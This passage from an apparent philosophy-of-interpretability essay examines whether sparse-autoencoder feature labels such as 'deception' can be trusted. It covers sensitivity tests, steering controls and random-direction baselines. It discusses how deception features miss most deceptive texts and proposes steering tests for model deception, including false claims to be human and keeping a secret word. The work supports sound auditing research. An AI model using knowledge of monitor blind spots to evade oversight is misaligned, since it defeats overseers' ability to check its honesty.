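Bad writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain the failures. Tian and colleagues showed people new passages that had failed to activate a feature, along with some of the feature's real examples. The people rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the feature.

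The 6% probably understates the problem for a whole autoencoder. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped responding when their examples were shortened, which removed 79% of the features in their million-feature autoencoders. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate feature for algebra.

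The study deliberately left labels out of the instructions for writing new passages. In early trials, adding an automated label made the passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A good sensitivity score therefore means that the feature responds consistently to something, but its label could still be wrong. To test the label, we have to write texts from it, as in the input tests described earlier, and count how many activate the feature.

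Low sensitivity matters most when somebody draws a conclusion from a feature being inactive. A deception feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 will be inactive on about four out of five deceptive texts of the kind it is supposed to respond to. An auditor who finds it inactive throughout a conversation has learned little about whether the model was honest.

### Trying to prove the label wrong

High sensitivity isn't enough, because a feature that is active on nearly every token, as the climate change one was, would have high sensitivity for almost any label. We also need texts that the label excludes but that are close to the ones it includes. For "medical advice", recipes are a much harder test than football reports. The "reasoning" features that Ma and colleagues studied looked convincing when compared with ordinary text, but not when compared with texts written to prove the label wrong.

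Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, chose difficult texts systematically. Automated labels tend to be too broad, and often give a single meaning to a feature that responds to several unrelated things. So they searched for sentences very similar to those that activate a feature but that don't activate it. If the label covers such a sentence, it is too broad. These sentences refuted labels more effectively than the usual comparison texts did. They also split each description into components, so that a feature with several triggers didn't need a single label, and revised the descriptions step by step.

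For a feature labeled "Acts of deception and dishonesty", the close cases would include a news report about fraud, a detective story, a joke and an honest mistake. None of them is an attempt by the model to deceive anyone. If the feature is active on all of them, the label might still be an acceptable name for a subject, but it couldn't support a conclusion about the model's own honesty.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports such a test for role-play, comparing Llama 3.1 8B's activity when it answers as an ordinary assistant, plays a character and writes a story. One feature, which the paper links to what it calls "Immersive Simulation Mode", was active in all of the role-play and story samples and none of the ordinary assistant samples. But it was also active in 85% of samples from a text-continuation control, so it may be responding partly to continuing a text rather than to acting a part.

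This suggests a direct check on Berg and colleagues' argument. If the denials are role-play, role-play features should be active when the unsteered model makes those denials. Steering can't show whether they are, because it also works on inactive features. If Llama 3.3's features resembled the one in the smaller model, they would be inactive during an ordinary denial, and a semirealist would then have a detected response that counts against step 6.

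### Effects that nobody used to write the label

A label deserves more trust when it predicts the result of an experiment that wasn't used to write it. The question about the hex value of green gave one small success of this kind. A deception label should be tested on a prediction that rival labels don't make.

One test would be to ask Llama whether it is human while amplifying the features. If the features make the model deceive, false claims to be human should become more common. If they only promote talk about pretence, the model might describe itself as a machine imitating a person. Another test would be to give the model a word to keep secret. If the features cause deception, suppressing them should make the model more likely to reveal the word, but should not change how accurately it names the capital of France, which it was not told to hide. If suppression improved both answers equally,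 "accuracy" would be a better label than "deception".

Even success in these tests wouldn't show that reports of experience are accurate. For that, we would want to know whether suppressing F1–F6 improves a model's reports about internal states that researchers can check. Berg and colleagues cite experiments by Jack Lindsey in which models sometimes detected a change that researchers had made to their activations. If suppression made such reports more accurate, that would be some evidence that it improves self-report. If it only made the model say "yes" more often, including when nobody had changed anything, the reports of consciousness would look like part of a general tendency to agree.

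A label can describe a feature's responses well and still fail to predict what steering will do. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied a feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that separates subjects the model has learned about from subjects it hasn't. It correctly ranks a pair containing one of each about 81% of the time. Vicentino concludes that steering with features like this to reduce invented facts only appears to work and actually induces them.

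### Which uses need the label?

To predict the effect of intervening on a feature, we need to know only its role. An engineer who wanted Llama to claim consciousness less often after self-referential prompts could amplify F1–F6, measure the claims on a fresh sample of prompts and check what else had changed. The engineer would have to worry about the lower truthfulness score that comes with amplification, but wouldn't need to decide whether the features represent deception.

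The role is also enough for some kinds of monitoring. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 conversations, establish independently which ones contain a lie, and find that F5 is active in 80% of those with a lie and 5% of the others. They can use F5 as an alarm for similar conversations, with known error rates, even if nobody can say what it represents. Those rates may not hold for other kinds of conversation, and anyone who expects them to because F5 is called "the deception feature" is relying on the label.

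Claims about what a model intends or conceals depend on the label being accurate. "The model denied being conscious because it was deceiving us" is a claim about why the model gave an answer, and neither the 96% nor the 16% can support it without evidence about what the features represent. Similarly, the reassuring claim "No deception feature was active, so the model was being honest" holds only if the features respond to the model's own deception and rarely miss it, and the model has no other way to deceive.

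Suppose a feature labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" becomes highly active while a model summarises a company's accounts. The model might be hiding a loss, or it might be accurately describing a fraud. An auditor can report the activity and compare the summary with the accounts. Until tests have shown that the feature separates lying from writing about lies, the comparison is better evidence of whether the model is lying.

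## Is belief in the causal role alone a stable position?

Someone who believes in a feature's measured role but suspends judgement about its label faces two objections. The first is that role claims may be so easy to satisfy that they aren't worth believing. The second is that it may be impossible to state a role without using something like a label, in which case nobody could believe in the role while suspending judgement about the label.

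### Almost any direction does something

Saying that a direction affects the output is about as informative as saying that electrons are whatever makes a tube glow. It rules out little, as an experiment in *Many Are My Names* shows. The researchers drew 50 random directions at each of three layers and gave each a strength taken from the peak activations of real features. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of these directions passed the study's test for a visible effect on the output.

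Most random directions change the output somehow, but few change it in a given way. None of the 150 had the effects that the study classes as bringing out the model's assistant persona. Between 5% and 10% changed the tone of the text, but only towards a few moods such as "melancholic" and "soft".

This suggests that a role claim has to be specific enough that comparable directions would fail it. Researchers then have to decide which directions are comparable. *SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on auditing steering experiments, describes three options, the simplest of which is a random direction of the same length. But a random direction may point where the activations hardly vary, so a stricter one is drawn at random from the eight-dimensional subspace in which they vary most.

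The third comparison applies to directions that researchers build from pairs of contrasting texts, by subtracting one text's activations from the other's and averaging the differences. The comparison direction is made by flipping the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which should scramble whatever the pairs had in common. *SteerCheck* warns that a direction made this way may still be related to the one under test. Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 0.2), (0.8, −0.2) and (1.2, 0), with an average of (1, 0). Flipping the second gives an average of about (0.47, 0.13), only 16 degrees away from the original. If this scrambled direction also had a strong effect, that would hardly count against the original, because the two directions are nearly the same.

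Good steering directions can outperform strict controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested directions built from contrasting pairs at 109 settings. They scored 0.124 on average on a measure of how far steering moved the model towards the intended behaviour, while three kinds of comparison direction stayed near zero. One of those kinds disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the original directions did, so general disruption can't explain the difference. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for a direction that affects how often a model declines to answer. Random directions produced no clear trend as their strength increased, though the researchers ran that comparison only once.

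A claim about what a direction does can be too general even if the direction outperforms random ones. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with five random vectors of the same length, using four ways of encoding the answers to a question. The paper measured the direction's advantage over a random vector on each question, then divided the average advantage by its standard deviation. The result was between 4.7 and 5.5 for three of the encodings and zero for the fourth, which reversed the answers. An average of zero can hide effects that cancel out, but "this direction promotes the behaviour" is clearly too broad a claim unless it specifies the encoding.

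A claim worth making about an autoencoder feature might be that, on 60 prescriptions, removing it lowers the score for "mg" more than removing any of 50 random directions of the same size. If the feature were no different from the random directions, it would come first out of 51 only about 2% of the time. Comparing it with other features that are active on the same texts would be better still. The triviality objection therefore defeats vague role claims but not specific ones like this. Even a specific effect doesn't make the direction one of the network's own units, and *How Far Can You Steer?* states the same limit on its own result.

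### Descriptions of roles use concepts too

The description "active on the token 'coff'" groups many inputs under a short English phrase, as a label does. If labels are suspect because they use human concepts, this description should be suspect too.

The objection extends to the measurements. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that all observations of a network depend on theory. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. Some designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. So choosing which numbers to record already involves a theory about what networks contain.

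A semirealist can accept all of this, because the reason for doubting a label was never that it contains concepts. Labels are doubtful to the extent that they go beyond what anybody has measured, and descriptions of the same feature differ greatly in this respect:

| Description | What it adds to the record | How to check the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "coff" in "coffeeshop" and "coffin" in one passage | Nothing | No check needed |
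| Active on the token "coff" wherever it occurs | Other words and other passages | A computer can search for the token |
| Active on text about coffee | Texts that don't contain the token | Somebody has to judge what each text is about |
| Represents coffee | A function in the network's handling of coffee | Interventions, and a theory of representation |

The assumptions behind the autoencoder don't undermine the first two rows either. The encoder's equation defines the feature's value, and that value can track "coff" even in a network where most features are not directions. The assumptions matter to the claim that the autoencoder has found the network's own parts.

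Common ways of scoring labels can hide how far a label goes beyond the evidence. The research group EleutherAI points out that a model predicting activations from a broad label could mark the word "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only in directions for bus passengers. If nearly all the test passages are about buses, "the word 'stop'" will seem an excellent label. In ordinary text, the feature might be active on only one "stop" in five, so the label would be wrong about the other four. As an alternative, EleutherAI shows a language model whole passages and asks which ones contain the feature. Some passages are drawn from every level of the feature's activity, and in others the feature is inactive.

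A concept's familiarity also doesn't show that it adds little. In the post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. He doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. If he is right, we have to separate roles from labels by counting untested predictions, rather than by allowing only simple words in descriptions of roles.

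The objection therefore rules out a sharp boundary between roles and labels. But there are still clear cases on either side, as there are with Psillos's complaint that detection comes in degrees. For example, "the token 'coff'" is clearly a safer description than "coffee".

### If a concept is its causal role

Another critic might say that a feature's role and its label are the same thing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the concept a feature represents is "determined by the causal role of that feature in model behavior". On this view, the label "medical advice" is true exactly when the feature has the role that goes with medical advice, so it would make no sense to believe in the role and doubt the label.

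This conclusion overlooks the difference between the complete role and the part that researchers have measured. The complete role covers every text the network could receive and every context in which the feature could act. For the invented feature, a prescription alone wasn't enough to choose between "medical advice" and "quantities with units", although the complete role was. We can therefore be confident about the measured part of a role and still doubt a label that depends on the rest.

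We also need to know which causal role belongs to the concept. A person who has the concept of coffee can order a cup, recognise the plant and explain why somebody can't sleep. No single feature is likely to do all of this, so a feature's role will match the concept's only partly, and two people who agree about every measurement can disagree about whether the match is close enough.

The right match may also depend on where in the network we look. Smith agrees that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, but he sees no reason to expect one fixed use. In small Pythia language models, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. The examples that activated these features most strongly suggested something narrower. If use determines meaning, "plural noun" could be the right label for a feature in that computation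 but not in general.

A further difficulty is that if everything a feature does helped to determine its concept, the feature could never be wrong. Its activity on "coffin" would just show that its concept covered coffins. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a test for Harding's requirement that a representation could be mistaken. Researchers take the activity from a text that has some property, insert it into a run on a text that lacks the property, and check whether the model then wrongly treats the second text as having it.

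A feature's effects can help us choose between labels when its responses can't. If the "coff" feature's activity on "coffin" made the model more likely to mention hot drinks when writing about a funeral, there would be a case for calling that activity a mistake about coffee. If it only made words beginning with "coff" more likely, the feature would be better described as tracking letters.

Facts about a feature's causal role can also show what kind of thing its label should name. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that not all autoencoder features clearly correspond to concepts in the philosopher's sense. Some may correspond to whole propositions, and some perhaps to attitudes such as goals. "Deception" could name a topic, the judgement that a text is deceptive, or the goal of deceiving somebody. These would affect what a model does in different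 ways, so a full account of the role should distinguish them even though the usual label doesn't.

The critic is therefore right that evidence about causal roles can establish a label. On Gur-Arieh and colleagues' view, the claim that a label fits a feature is a very long claim about the feature's causal role, and enough measurements would settle it. A semirealist can accept this, since a property is auxiliary only until somebody detects it. Nobody has yet detected most of the properties a label implies, so those remain auxiliary.

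### Would success be a miracle?

A defender of labels can borrow the miracle argument for scientific realism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks in two stages.

They first argue that networks predict data outside their training set so well that it would be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then make a similar argument about researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't at least roughly match the computation inside the network. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation".

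A standard antirealist reply to the first stage is that training adjusts a network until it predicts well, so its success is no more surprising than the survival of well-adapted animals. This explains why we have successful networks, but not why a network that fits its training data also succeeds on new data. Some correspondence between the network and the world would explain that well. But the correspondence could belong to the network as a whole rather than to any direction that an autoencoder picks out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assume that features take the form that autoencoders are designed to find.

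Their second stage sets a high standard by requiring the explanation to be right at each layer as well as about the final output. They suggest that an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind we use to add hours on a clock) may meet it. They add that some other explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

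When an explanation does succeed, we should ask which parts of it produced the success. Fresnel's predictions depended on his equations, not on the aether. Similarly, an explanation of a network predicts activations from directions, weights and measured effects, and the predictions would be the same if we replaced every label with a code. This success supports the roles, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conclusion is about variables of computation, not the words we use for them.

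Labels sometimes produce successful predictions of their own, as "green in hex codes" did, and each success is evidence for the label. But it should count only for what the prediction tested, which in that case was one question about one colour.

Researchers have sometimes reasoned this way implicitly. In a later comment on his post, Smith recalls that autoencoders seemed to find interpretable features almost magically, which looked to many people like confirmation that networks work with linear features. That inference is sound only if interpretable features would be unlikely to appear if networks did not work this way.

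Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether scores for feature labels differ between trained and random models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked tokens in sample passages as places where the feature was active. Only some of the marks were correct, and the language model used the label to judge which ones.

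For the larger models, the labels often scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones. The researchers also ran a control in which a word's input vector changed at random every time the word appeared. Scores there fell close to chance, so the scoring method did not give high scores to everything. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer networks.

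Features found in a random network can have good labels because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "man", and a labeller can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of zero, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random networks it generally stayed lower and didn't show the same growth. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, but it reveals a difference between trained and random networks that the label scores don't.

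These results considerably weaken the miracle argument for labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the features a network has learned to use get a high label score, and that 80% of other features do too. If we start with even odds, a high score raises the probability that the network has learned to use a feature from 50% to only 53%. If only 5% of other features got a high score, the probability would rise to 95%. The argument depends on few other features getting high scores, and Heap and colleagues show that we can't assume this. A high score still supports the claim that the label describes what the feature responds to, at least on passages like those in the test.

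### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

Sceptics about features can also doubt that the directions themselves deserve much belief. Smith accepts, on what he considers good evidence, that networks represent some or many things as directions. But he doubts what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which says that networks represent everything, or nearly everything, as directions, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If this hypothesis were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a network.

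He gives several reasons to doubt it. For example, computer programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A network could have a direction like this, and nobody would understand it by reading the texts that activated it most.

A system can also know something without representing it explicitly, a point Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched through many possible continuations. The reasons for the choice are spread over the whole search, and there may be no internal variable that stands for them. In a language model, a goal could be a pattern in many separate habits, with no "goal" feature.

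A semirealist has to give up little if Smith is right. "Removing this direction lowers this score on these texts" doesn't imply that every part of the network is a direction or that this direction has a simple meaning. A counter has a causal role even if no one finds a good label for it. But a complete list of feature roles could leave out much of what the network does, some of which might matter for safety.

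### Structure in the data

Autoencoders may also find patterns in the text that the network doesn't use, as Bricken and colleagues warned. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls these "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model".

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical case in which developers train a model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes it. The autoencoder will probably find a feature for Wikipedia's style of citation, although learning one would not have helped the model in training. The feature's response profile would be real, but its effect profile might contain only effects that a random direction would also produce. In that case,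 a semirealist would believe only in the responses.

Optimising for sparsity can also hide how a network divides things up. In one of the Apollo post's examples, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. But sparsity favours "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because only one of these is active at a time. All four labels would fit their examples perfectly, but none would name anything the later layers use.

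### The network that draws a giraffe

A thought experiment extends this to a whole network. Somebody types "draw me a giraffe", and the first half of the network converts the request into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length. The second half draws an animal from those numbers alone, and none of them represents "giraffe". An autoencoder trained on the second half would probably still find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". If we set the numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

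Suppose we use two variables instead of fifty, neck length and number of spots, and a giraffe is (4, 3). An autoencoder learns a "giraffe" feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6), whose activation on a giraffe is 5. A horse is (1, 0). If we steer the drawing of a horse by adding five units of the feature, we get (5, 3), an animal with a very long neck and a giraffe's spots.

The feature is active on requests for giraffes, and adding it makes drawings more like giraffes. These claims about its role remain true when we learn how the network works, but the claim that the second half uses a concept of a giraffe is false. "Adds four units of neck for every three units of spots" would describe the effect better than "giraffe", because we could also use it to predict what happens when we add the feature to a drawing of a horse.

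An experiment could distinguish the two accounts. Adding (4, 0) to the horse changes only the first variable, so the network should draw a horse with a long neck and no spots. The label "giraffe" gives us no reason to expect this. So we discover that a label misdescribes the network by measuring more roles, including those of directions that the autoencoder didn't pick out.

The thought experiment doesn't show that language models work like this. A drawing network always does the same task, whereas a language model does many unrelated ones, such as describing animals, continuing Latin sentences and writing code. It rarely needs the variables for all of them at once. Sparse features could therefore be a good way to separate the tasks, even if they blur the variables within each one.

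A network might also use both sets of directions. One part could use an "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while another could use a "size" direction to work out whether an animal would fit in a room. "Elephant" would then be a unit for one computation but not the other, and no single list of features would be correct for the whole network.

### What the role claim keeps

If the sceptics are right, a role claim still describes what happens when we intervene on the network, but may not describe how it behaves when we leave it alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention on part of a network's activations can have exactly the intended effect and still mislead researchers about how the network works.

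For example, suppose the first entry of h is 1 for texts about weight and 0 for texts about volume, the second entry is 0 for every text, and later layers read only the second entry. A weight text has a component of 0.71 along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), and a volume text has a component of 0, so the direction seems to respond to weight. To give the volume text the weight text's value, we add 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.5, 0.5). This raises the second entry to 0.5, which changes the output.

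This direction's responses and effects suggest that the network uses it to distinguish weight from volume. Ablating it on a text about weight also changes the output. But the undisturbed network's output never depends on the distinction. We can discover this by intervening on the two entries separately, since changing the first doesn't affect the output and the second never varies unless we change it.

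The role claim survives as a claim about interventions ("Moving the activations along this direction changes the output") but fails as "The network uses this direction to tell weight from volume." A semirealist should therefore keep to the first wording until somebody has tested the second.

Whether the network uses a direction also affects how far we can extend a role claim to new cases. The post on whether models and autoencoders learn the same features gives the hypothetical example of a feature for "strategic deception", found while a model plays the games Risk and Civilization. The model might be using a broader variable for power dynamics that happened to produce similar activity whenever deception occurred in those games. The feature's measured responses would be correct for those games, but someone who relied on the feature elsewhere would miss deception that arose from the broader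 variable in a different way.

Researchers can investigate this without settling any question about labels. The same post proposes the challenge of distinguishing five real autoencoder features from five invented ones with similar properties by how the model responds to them, without looking at the dataset. If the model responds differently to the real ones, that is evidence that they belong to the model and not only to the data.

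The Apollo post recommends using information about later computation when choosing directions. In the invented network, the score for "mg" is h₁ + 0.5h₂, so it rises fastest along (1, 0.5). This direction can be read from the weights, but not from any collection of activations. The "medical advice" feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), is about 27 degrees away from it. Ablating the feature therefore lowers the score for "mg", but part of what ablation removes doesn't affect that score.
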